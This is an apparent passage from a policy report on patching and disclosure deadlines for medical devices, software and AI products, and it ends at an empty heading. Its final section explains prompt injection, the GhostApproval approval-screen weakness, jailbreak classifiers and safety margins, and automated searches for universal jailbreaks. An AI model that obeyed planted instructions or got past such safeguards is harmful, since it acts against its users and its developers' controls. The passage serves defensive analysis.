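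Many devices contain software that the maker bought from another company. In October 2019 the FDA warned about URGENT/11, a group of flaws in communication software used in many kinds of devices. Each maker had to work out which of its products contained the software, then adapt and validate a fix for each affected product.

The hospital then has to find a time when no patient needs the device. Staff may have to update pumps or monitors one at a time, and software alone doesn't fix every flaw. In 2021 Fresenius Kabi released new software for flaws in its infusion system but found that about 1,200 pumps also needed hardware changes.

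Devices also outlast the support for their software. A September 2022 FBI notice put the working life of medical device hardware at 10 to 30 years, far longer than most software makers provide patches. The FDA wants device makers to tell customers in advance when support will end and to warn them that the risk will grow afterwards. A hospital can then replace a working machine, isolate it from the network or accept the risk.

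### A pacemaker flaw, from warning to fix

In 2016 an outside research firm found flaws in heart implants made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought in January 2017. An attacker within radio range could have changed an implant's settings or drained its battery. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists the dates of the warning and the later updates.

| Date | Event | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
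| 9 January 2017 | FDA warns about the implants and their home transmitter | 0 |
| 29 August 2017 | Abbott releases new firmware for the pacemakers | 232 |
| 17 April 2018 | Abbott releases further firmware for other heart implants | 463 |

The company had a patch for the home transmitter ready on the day of the warning, but the implants' firmware, the software built into them, took much longer to patch. Part of the delay came before the warning. In an April 2017 letter, the FDA criticised the company for failing to incorporate the findings of a 2014 outside security assessment into its own risk ratings.

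Pacemaker patients had to visit a clinic to get the new firmware. The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. In the company's earlier firmware updates, 0.023% of devices had lost their settings and 0.003% had stopped working completely. At those rates, updating all of the roughly 465,000 affected pacemakers in the US would have wiped the settings of about 107 and disabled about 14.

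The FDA knew of no attack on any patient's implant. If a failed update and a disabling attack were equally harmful, the update would have been worthwhile only for patients whose chance of such an attack was above about 1 in 33,000. The true threshold is lower, because a failure in a clinic, where a doctor can respond, is less dangerous than one at home. Still, a doctor could reasonably have advised waiting if a patient's heart depended on the pacemaker for every beat. A three-day deadline would have left no room for that judgement, and clinics couldn't have seen 465,000 people in that time.

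### The 2016 guidance and its 60 days

The 2016 guidance sorts flaws by the danger they pose to patients. The maker judges how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, and the FDA suggests using a scoring system such as CVSS for this. A maker that can't estimate the probability of harm may assume the worst and set it to one. The maker also rates how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". It then has to decide whether the risk is controlled, meaning low enough to accept, or uncontrolled.

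Makers count only physical harm to patients when they rate a flaw's risk. In one of the FDA's examples, a wrongly configured database in a laboratory analyser lets an intruder read patients' records but not change them, and the maker rates the risk as controlled. In another, malware has infected a blood gas analyser, but the risk is still controlled because the malware doesn't alter the readings. Makers can deal with controlled risks through routine updates, which they generally don't have to report at the time.

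When the risk is uncontrolled, a federal regulation known as Part 806 requires the maker to report the flaw and its correction to the FDA. The agency has said it does not intend to enforce this requirement if the maker meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan for the fix.
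- Within 60 days of learning of the flaw, it fixes the flaw, validates the change and distributes the fix.
- It takes an active part in an organisation through which companies share information about threats, and sends that organisation its notices to customers.

A maker that takes 90 days therefore breaks no rule by missing the 60-day target, but it loses the exemption from reporting. *From QMSR to the EU CRA* (2026), by MedCrypt, which sells device security, calls a 30- to 60-day patch cycle "the current FDA-enforced standard", but this overstates the target's legal force.

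The incentive is also weakened by the requirement that a maker file a Part 806 report within 10 working days of starting a correction. Suppose a maker tells hospitals on day 30 to disconnect a device and finishes the patch on day 75. If the notice counts as the start of the correction, the report is due around day 44, but the maker does not lose the exemption until day 60. A cautious maker will file the report early in case the patch is late, and after that the exemption gives it no further reason to finish by day 60.

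A maker can also meet the target without removing the flaw. The FDA's definition of remediation includes protections outside the device, such as a change to the hospital's network, if they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The agency accepts that these may sometimes be a long-term solution.

Such protections can interfere with patient care. On 30 January 2025 the FDA warned about flaws in patient monitors sold under the names Contec and Epsimed, which display vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure. No patch was available that day. The FDA told users who relied on remote monitoring to unplug the monitors and stop using them, and other users to disconnect them from the network. A monitor taken off the network still works at the bedside, but a nurse at a central station can't see its readings.

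### What section 524B requires

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, making security a legal condition for selling many new devices. The section took effect on 29 March 2023 and covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the internet criterion broadly, so a device with a USB port can qualify even if its maker never intended it to go online.

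The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* requires an application to sell a device to include a plan to deal "in a reasonable time" with flaws found after the sale. The maker must offer patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on "a reasonably justified regular cycle", and for "critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks" "as soon as possible out of cycle". It must also give the FDA a list of the device's software components.

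The section sets no number of days. The FDA asks each maker to include a timeline for developing and releasing patches in its plan, and to justify it. An internet-connected thermometer could have a longer patch cycle than a surgical robot because a fault in it would do less harm. But an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other machines on the same network, so the maker also has to consider what the device connects to. The FDA also wants the plan to cover flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, though it doesn't ask makers to adopt the catalog's due dates.

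| Act | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maker submits a plan for handling flaws | With the application to sell the device | Binding for devices under section 524B |
| Maker offers routine patches | On a regular cycle that the maker justifies | Binding for devices under section 524B |
| Maker offers critical patches | "As soon as possible" | Binding for devices under section 524B |
| Maker reports a correction of an uncontrolled risk | 10 working days after starting it | Binding, but the FDA may not enforce it |
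| Maker warns customers of an uncontrolled risk | 30 days after learning of the flaw | Recommended |
| Maker distributes a fix for an uncontrolled risk | 60 days after learning of the flaw | Recommended |
| Hospital installs the patch | No limit in these rules | – |

The last row shows a serious gap. CISA's directive covers hospitals run by civilian agencies, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, but most US hospitals have no comparable deadline.

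Section 524B also leaves out much of the equipment already in hospitals. It applies when a maker submits an application, so a device sold before March 2023 falls outside it until the maker changes the device enough to need a new application. Without such a change, a machine with a 30-year life could stay outside the section until the early 2050s. The FDA can still act against an unsafe older device under its general powers.

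The February 2026 guidance changed little about patching. The FDA had already added its explanation of section 524B in June 2025 (FDA, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, 2025). According to *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the new version mainly replaces references to the agency's old quality regulation with references to its successor. The FDA issued it under its procedure for minor changes and technical clarifications (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance to align with quality management*, 2026).

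The new quality regulation, however, is binding. It took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard that requires makers to manage risks and have procedures for correcting problems. The FDA can therefore act against a maker that has no working process for handling flaws, even though makers don't have to follow its advice on how to run one.

### Enforcement before and after a sale

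The FDA has the most influence before a device goes on sale. Blue Goat Cyber, which advises device makers, says the agency can put an application on hold if required security information is missing. The FDA can also refuse an application over a weakness in the product itself. The agency's example is alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption to withstand a newly discovered threat. If the maker can't supply adequate test data, the FDA would probably rule that the software is not "substantially equivalent" to the older product it is based on, which blocks that route to market.

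The FDA can use this review to judge whether a maker has a credible plan, but it relies partly on inspections to check whether the maker still follows the plan five years later. MedCrypt reports that the FDA's rewritten inspection manual includes instructions to check whether companies meet the patching duties in section 524B, and that inspectors now routinely examine how companies handle flaws. Violating the section's requirements is a prohibited act, for which the government can seek an injunction, seizure of products or criminal prosecution.

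Reporting deadlines are the easiest to enforce, as an FDA warning letter published in January 2026 shows. Beta Bionics had fixed a flaw in its iLet insulin pump with a software update but had not sent the FDA a Part 806 report within 10 working days. The FDA had already cited a cybersecurity failure in a 2017 warning letter to Abbott, although MedCrypt believed the Beta Bionics letter was the first public one to do so. The violation MedCrypt describes was the late report rather than the timing of the patch. Inspectors can prove that a report was late by comparing two dates, but to prove that a patch did not come "as soon as possible" they would have to show how much faster the company could have been.

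The FDA also oversees device recalls, which can be corrections made on site, such as a software update, without returning the product. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a recall that November of widely used medical imaging software with a critical flaw that put patients' diagnostic records at risk. A recall makes the problem public and gets customers to act, but it doesn't show whether the maker responded quickly after learning of the flaw.

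The Justice Department used a different law against Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA. In June 2022 the FDA warned laboratories about a flaw in the software of several Illumina instruments. In July 2025 the company agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment. The department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines with security flaws, lacked an adequate programme to find and fix them, and falsely said that its software met security standards. The department argued that the claims were false whether or not anybody had attacked a machine. The settlement included no finding of liability.

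This law is a serious threat to companies that sell to the government, but it punishes them for false statements rather than for slow patching. A maker that promised little and was truthful about it would be harder to pursue. The case also depended on an insider, a former Illumina manager who brought the original lawsuit and received $1.9 million of the settlement.

### How long device flaws stay open

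The FDA recommends that makers record how long they take to patch a flaw after identifying it, and how long the patch then takes to reach every device in use. These figures would show whether a delay came from the maker or from hospitals. But makers provide the figures only when available, in applications and annual reports that are mostly confidential. Nobody seems to have published survival curves for medical device flaws like those Qualys drew for KEV flaws.

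Most of the public evidence consists of one-time counts. The security company Palo Alto Networks examined more than 200,000 infusion pumps on hospital networks. It reported in March 2022, more than two years after the FDA's warning, that 52% were still exposed to two of the URGENT/11 flaws disclosed in 2019. The sample is large, but the company sells protection for such devices, and its customers may not be typical. The figure also doesn't show how many pumps had no patch available, or how many hospitals had protected them by other means.

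The FBI's 2022 notice cited research finding that 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-connected devices in hospitals had known critical flaws. That figure comes from private research too, and it includes equipment that isn't medical. It also doesn't show how long the flaws had been open. Such counts can't give a typical time to fix, because they include old flaws that nobody fixes but miss most flaws that are fixed within a month.

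Both figures predate section 524B, so they can't show whether it has made patching faster. A rough calculation suggests patients could wait months for a fix even if makers met the FDA's target. If a maker took 60 days and a hospital then took 43, the median in Verizon's data on ordinary organisations, the device would be vulnerable for 103 days after the maker learned of the flaw. Hospitals may well take longer than ordinary organisations, because they may have to check on a patient before restarting a machine.

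### Flexibility and secrecy

The best argument for a flexible standard is that the right delay varies widely between devices. A maker can update software on a hospital server in days, but should take longer over a pacemaker's firmware because a mistake could kill the patient. The record of attacks also gives little reason to rush patches into implants. In the cases listed on its cybersecurity page, the FDA knew of no injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents, and of no deliberate targeting of a device in clinical use.

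That record understates the danger to hospitals as a whole. The FDA's guidance notes that the WannaCry ransomware affected medical devices as well as hospital systems, and that a 2020 attack on a German hospital forced it to divert patients. If attackers use a minor device to get into a hospital's network, they can delay care for patients who never used that device. A manufacturer that considers only the patients who use its device may therefore wrongly rate a risk as controlled.

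The maker assigns this rating itself, and it has an incentive to call a risk controlled because it then avoids the 60-day target and can leave the patch until its next regular update. A retailer has a similar incentive under the card rules to rank a flaw as "high" instead of "critical". To check whether a maker has been too slow, an outsider would need to know when it learned of the flaw, how it rated the risk and what timeline it gave the FDA. Usually only the maker and the FDA have all of this information, whereas anyone can look up the due date for a KEV entry.

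The FDA could make the standard easier to check without setting one deadline for every device. It could ask makers to publish the patch timelines from their plans, along with the dates when they learned of each serious flaw and released the fix. A pacemaker company could still justify a much longer timeline than a hospital software company, but customers could see whether it had met that timeline. Attackers might learn a little from the timelines, so makers could withhold the dates for each flaw until they had released a fix.

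Hospitals could also demand timelines in their contracts. MedCrypt cites a 2026 industry survey in which 84% of healthcare organisations included security requirements when buying devices, and 56% had rejected a device on security grounds, up from 46% a year earlier.

AI may make the current timelines harder to justify. MedCrypt argues that a 30- to 60-day cycle assumes attackers work at human speed, and that device makers should aim to deliver fully tested patches within 24 hours. The FDA does not appear to have issued its own statement in 2026 on vulnerabilities found by AI, or to have shortened its targets because of them. The closest 2026 item on its cybersecurity page is a 22 April discussion paper by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, on analysing the risks of evolving technologies. MedCrypt describes the paper as covering AI.

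A 24-hour target may be achievable for some hospital software, but it would leave almost no time to validate patches for implants. The 30 days that makers have to warn customers would be easier to shorten. A maker can usually tell hospitals to isolate a device long before a tested patch is ready, but it must first check that disconnecting the device won't harm patients more than the flaw would.

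## Deadlines on software makers: disclosure periods and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Users can meet a patching deadline only if somebody has written a patch. Outside a few regulated industries such as medical devices, the pressure on software makers to write one comes mostly from coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw sets the date for making it public.

### Deadlines set by finders

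CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre behind the sorting method in CISA's new directive, also passes researchers' reports on to software makers. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, and it still uses that limit. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, and a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. The centre publishes sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system.

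Economists have studied the length of this period as a way to influence makers. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models a body acting in the public interest that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, which affects how fast and how well the maker writes the patch. A long period leaves users exposed to attackers who find the flaw independently, but if the period is very short, the maker may rush the patch or the flaw may be published without one.

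Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days to fix them. The team had previously let makers choose the date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team publishes the details of a flaw 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install the patch. For example, a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the maker can finish within another 14 days. For flaws that attackers are already using, the maker gets seven days, with a possible extension of three.

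A software maker's patch may still have to go through another company before it reaches users. A phone company, for example, has to build a chip maker's fix into its own update. Project Zero therefore began a trial in July 2025 to alert companies further down the chain that a fix is coming (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it names the maker and product but gives no technical details.

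The resulting public list shows that by 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero had closed 57 of that year's reports, 54 of them within 90 days. The median time to close a report was 42 days. For 46 of the 57, the team didn't know when the first user's device had received the fix. Six other flaws were past their deadline and still unfixed. Five were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, including two that Project Zero had reported on 17 March.

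### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. It estimated that publishing a flaw multiplies the software maker's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if a maker has a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch for a secret flaw, the median time to a patch is about ten weeks. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the median falls to about four weeks.

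Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and they responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. Open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies. The results held in a second data set.

This is good evidence that publication matters, but it has two weaknesses as a test of deadlines. Finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish. They may publish a flaw because attackers are already using it, which would hurry the maker anyway. The study also estimates what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is meant to get the patch out before then.

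Project Zero's records come closer to testing the threat itself. Between February 2015 and July 2025, the team had 1,927 reports that makers had either fixed or let run past the deadline. Makers fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days, and 238 of the remaining 298 (80%) in the next 14 days. At their average pace over the first 90 days, they would have fixed only about a quarter of those 298 in that time. Some of the patches may have been nearly finished anyway, but such a sharp rise suggests that makers were working to the deadline. Project Zero's headline figure of 95.5% "fixed under deadline" includes patches from the extra 14 days.

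These makers are not typical. Schoen (2022) counted 376 Project Zero reports from 2019 to 2021, and almost half went to Microsoft or Apple. Both companies can move engineers onto an urgent patch, which a project run by two volunteers can't do.

Even Google has extended ten of its 2,103 deadlines. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors, which stayed secret for 216 days. Four of the ten were seven-day deadlines for flaws under active attack, and three of those were extended to about 100 days.

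### Thirty days for flaws found by AI

AI companies now find many flaws in other people's software, and they need disclosure rules too. In May 2026 Anthropic described its policy as the industry's usual one, with publication after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch. For reports the company makes from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, with publication when the patch comes out if that is sooner.

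Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 4 January 2027. The maker will have until 3 February to fix it, or 17 February if it is making progress and asks for the 14-day extension. Under the old policy, it would have had until 4 April. If the maker releases a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw that day but will usually withhold the full technical details until 19 February. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more. If the maker hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator and will still publish on schedule.

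When Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating. A busy maintainer therefore has a reason to rate a flaw as medium and gain 15 days. Retailers and device makers have a similar incentive when they rank their own flaws.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), by contrast, sets no fixed timelines. The company usually publishes only with the maker's consent, but it may publish without it if there is credible evidence of attacks, or if the maker can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI reasoned that its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. That is a fair point about the maker's workload, but a maker that knows it has no deadline can keep putting the work off, as makers did when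 Google's researchers let them choose.

At the long end, VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives makers 120 days but allows no extensions.

| Finder | Usual period | If attackers are using the flaw | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually shorter | Negotiable |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | 14 days, or 3 if under attack |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |
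| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high, 45 for others | 7 days | 14 days, or 7 if under attack |
| OpenAI | None set | May publish without consent | – |

Project Zero's list gives a rough idea of how demanding 30 days will be. On 3 November, 84 of its 2026 reports were at least 30 days old, and makers had fixed 18 of them (21%) within 30 days. The makers knew they had 90 days, so they could presumably have fixed others sooner. But they are mostly large companies, and most of them would have to work much faster than they do now.

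### What Project Glasswing found and what makers fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, uses Claude models to look for flaws in widely used software. Its public dashboard tracks each finding in open-source software from discovery to patch. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, preserves the figures for 22 May. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on disclosure rules, provide those for late August. Anthropic published the latest figures on 2 November.

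| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | – | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Identifiers issued | 88 | 462 | 733 |

The identifiers are CVE numbers and GitHub's own advisory numbers. They are an imperfect count of repairs, because one flaw can have both and some maintainers release a fix without publishing an advisory. The May figure also covers only patched flaws.

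Review is the first bottleneck. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the findings, and by November they had checked 6,376 of the 37,966. They confirmed 94% of these as real, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by this route. Some confirmed flaws were already known, and Anthropic attributes much of the remaining backlog to a lack of capacity. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, and may include false alarms.

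Repair is slower still. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat lower, since the May count may include duplicates; Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in November, according to its *About this dashboard*. Even so, the contrast with Project Zero is large. Project Zero had made about a hundred reports in 2026, mostly to big companies, while Anthropic had sent five thousand reports to 680 open-source projects.

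Garrity found that in late August the dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's ledger of individual findings listed 202. Eighteen flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If that gap persists under the 2027 policy, about 40% of flaws will get 45 days instead of the 30 that Claude's rating would have given them.

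### Maintainers' complaints and the finders' answers

In April 2026, the open-source maintainer Stanley complained of a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Each report takes time to check even when it is wrong, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's model produced five reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five reports are far too few to support the 80% error rate "at scale" that *Policy Pulse* draws from them. The outside firms' 94% doesn't measure how many reports were useful, because it counts real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer won't fix.

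Stanley didn't ask for longer deadlines. Stanley was tempted to stop keeping reports of flaws found by AI secret, because if one researcher's model can find a flaw, somebody else's probably can too. The 18 flaws that makers fixed before Anthropic reported them give this some support, since other people had evidently found at least some of them. Stanley also worried that maintainers who use AI services to write their patches might leak the flaw through the services' training data.

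Anthropic tries to make its reports easier to handle. Its policy calls for human review, a suggested patch where possible, and agreement with a project on the pace before sending it large numbers of findings. It has also given $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others founded Akrites, a shared security response team for important open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse*.

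Agreeing on a pace for reports eases the load on maintainers, but it weakens the deadline because the 30 days start only when Anthropic sends the report. If a busy maintainer keeps a flaw waiting on Anthropic's list for four months, the flaw has no deadline during that time, and an attacker with a similar model may find it.

Project Zero has a different answer to the criticism that publishing an unpatched flaw endangers users. It says that most of its reports describe only one of several flaws an attacker would need, and that anyone skilled enough to turn a report into a working attack can usually find flaws without it. Project Zero also published only 60 flaws without a patch in the ten years to July 2025.

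That defence doesn't carry over well to Glasswing. On 2 November about 4,460 reported flaws had no known patch, and the 90-day periods for all of them will end by 31 January 2027 unless Anthropic extends them. Publishing even a tenth of them unpatched would far exceed the number Project Zero published unpatched in a decade. Project Zero was also counting on the labour of writing exploits to slow attackers down, and AI models have reduced that labour. A 30-day deadline is reasonable for a company with a security team, but for a small project with dozens of open reports it would often mean publication before a fix. How Anthropic uses its discretion to extend deadlines will therefore matter more than the length of the deadline in the policy.

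### The EU's reporting deadlines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal deadlines for makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, but so far only for reporting. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send three reports to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team. This also applies to products that were already on the market.

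| Report | Due |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker learns of the attacks |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker learns of the attacks |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |

The last deadline, for the final report, falls two weeks after the maker finishes a patch. A maker that takes 20 days has to send the report by day 34, and one that takes six months has six months and two weeks, so taking longer to patch doesn't breach any reporting deadline.

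The Act separately requires makers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" but sets no number of days. That wording resembles the "as soon as possible" in US law on medical devices, and it will be just as hard to enforce. Makers don't have to comply with the Act in full until December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. They will then also need a policy for coordinated disclosure.

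In late July, seven weeks before the deadline, *Policy Pulse* noted that ENISA's platform for filing reports wasn't live and that the public hadn't been able to test it. At launch, the platform didn't accept voluntary reports, and makers could file only through a web form with no automatic link to their own systems, so a company needed someone available at weekends to fill it in.

The 24-hour warning could do a lot of good if the authorities use it to alert users or other governments. Security companies and researchers supply most of the evidence of attacks behind CISA's catalog, and a legal duty on makers to report attacks could reveal some of it sooner. But the duty begins only when the maker knows about an attack, so a company that never looks for attacks has nothing to report. The authorities will also hold details of unpatched flaws that attackers are using, which makes their own systems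 an attractive target.

The Act's reporting deadlines also don't apply to most of the flaws that AI models find. Nearly all of the Glasswing flaws will be ones that nobody is known to have exploited, so the makers of the affected software don't have to report them to the EU. Until the duty to fix flaws takes effect, the only deadline most of those makers have is the disclosure date set by the finder.

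### A weakness without a patch

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery that doesn't fit any of these periods. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so software makers have no programming mistake to correct. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards that relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers.

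The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took this statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse.

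A 30-day or 90-day period would do harm here. A cryptographic standard runs in countless products, and two computers can change to a new one only if both support it. Publishing the method after 90 days would give it to attackers long before most organisations could switch. CERT/CC's policy permits later publication when a fix requires changing a standard, and Anthropic's policy lets the company adjust deadlines for exceptionally complex repairs.

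Secrecy also has drawbacks. As the companies point out, laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too, so they may find the same weaknesses. And because the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, a bank can't use it to decide which systems to move first.

The companies did set a deadline for their own systems, which they had planned to move over several years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Migrating on time protects only what an organisation encrypts afterwards. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses allow an attacker to decrypt messages. If they do, anyone who recorded traffic encrypted under the old standards could still read it later.

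## How fixing a jailbreak differs from patching software

Like the weaknesses in cryptography, a jailbreak doesn't usually come from a programming mistake, so the developer has no faulty line of code to correct. Existing deadlines cover many of the flaws in AI products that do come from programming mistakes.

### Three kinds of flaw

Some flaws are in ordinary software that runs alongside a model, such as Langflow, a tool for building AI applications and agents. In Langflow versions before 1.9.1, any logged-in user could run other users' workflows, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026). The cause is a missing permission check, which is a common mistake in web software and does not involve the model. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 7 July 2026 and gave agencies until 10 July to fix it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security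 advisory (AV26-670)* (2026) alerted Canadian organisations on 8 July. CISA listed another Langflow flaw two weeks later, as *Policy Pulse* noted. Existing rules are enough for flaws like these, because an agency can meet the deadline by installing the new version and an auditor can check the version number.

Other flaws are in products that let a model act for the user, such as assistants that write code or answer email. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. The product's maker can limit the damage by having the assistant ask before doing anything risky, but the approval step can also be flawed. In July 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a weakness in six coding assistants whose approval screens could mislead users about what they were allowing.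 Amazon and Cursor released patches with CVE identifiers, and Google released a patch with its identifier still to come, according to *Policy Pulse*. Anthropic disputed that this was a vulnerability, although it had added a relevant warning to its product nine days before Wiz's report arrived. A deadline tied to CVE identifiers would therefore have covered only some of the six products.

The model's developer can also train the model to resist prompt injection, which helps every product built on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that scores for resisting known attacks through search results and other tools rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. That is a large improvement, but a software patch that still failed against about one known attack in eleven would not count as a fix.

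Jailbreaks are weaknesses in a model's own safeguards. They don't normally get CVE identifiers, so CISA can't set due dates for them through the KEV catalog.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then add safety classifiers in case the training fails. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes how the company builds them. Staff write rules about what is harmful and what is acceptable, use them to generate many example conversations, and train the classifiers on the examples. To cover a new threat, they can change the rules and generate more examples. Anthropic also used large collections of harmless conversations to reduce the number of wrongly blocked requests.

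The version Anthropic described a year later works in two stages. The first stage uses very little compute to check the model's internal activity in every conversation, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that reads both the request and the answer. The system combines the two results into a score and blocks the answer if the score is too high.

The developer has to choose the limit above which an answer is blocked. A lower limit blocks more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it believes are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking the safety margin. For Claude Fable 5, the company aims to block work such as writing ransomware or developing exploits, and to allow debugging and installing patches. Some tasks fall in between, such as finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can already find. Anthropic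 does not consider these very dangerous, but it blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. It can widen or narrow the margin later.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the margin to distinguish three degrees of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but the answer falls inside the margin, so little harm is likely to follow. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a range of them with the same technique. A wider margin makes more jailbreaks minor, because an attacker has to get further past the classifier to reach anything dangerous.

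The distinction matters for deadlines because a rule that treated every jailbreak as urgent would make developers rush to protect the margin. But the developer decides where the margin ends and real harm begins, and others may disagree about a particular finding, as they did about the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026.

### From report to repair

OpenAI describes its routine for GPT-5.6 as reproducing a reported jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again. Staff have to run the reported technique repeatedly, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. They then collect variants, so that the fix blocks more than the exact wording in the report. They can add these variants to the classifier's training examples, retrain the model itself, or widen the safety margin.

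Before deploying a new classifier, developers have to check how many legitimate requests it blocks. Anthropic ran its January 2026 system alongside real traffic for a month and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Old jailbreaks remain useful as tests after a fix. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

OpenAI also tested how well one repair worked. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards off, the model solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely impaired the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. This result doesn't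 show how well the repair works against other jailbreaks.

Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 in June was similar. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### One update for every user

Most of the delay in fixing software comes after the patch exists, before users install it. This delay doesn't arise with a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because once the developer updates the classifier there, it checks every user's next request. A deadline for fixing jailbreaks in such a model would only have to bind the developer, since users would have no copies of their own to update.

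The developer also sees how people use the model. After learning of a jailbreak, it can search stored conversations for earlier uses of the technique and suspend the accounts responsible. A maker of database software can't usually tell which of its customers' servers an attacker has entered.

A temporary repair can also do less damage than disconnecting a server. If staff need time to build a precise classifier, they can widen the safety margin now and narrow it later. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. OpenAI similarly lets users retry on a less capable model. These fallbacks make it easier to block too much for a few days while staff work on a better repair.

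### Success as a percentage

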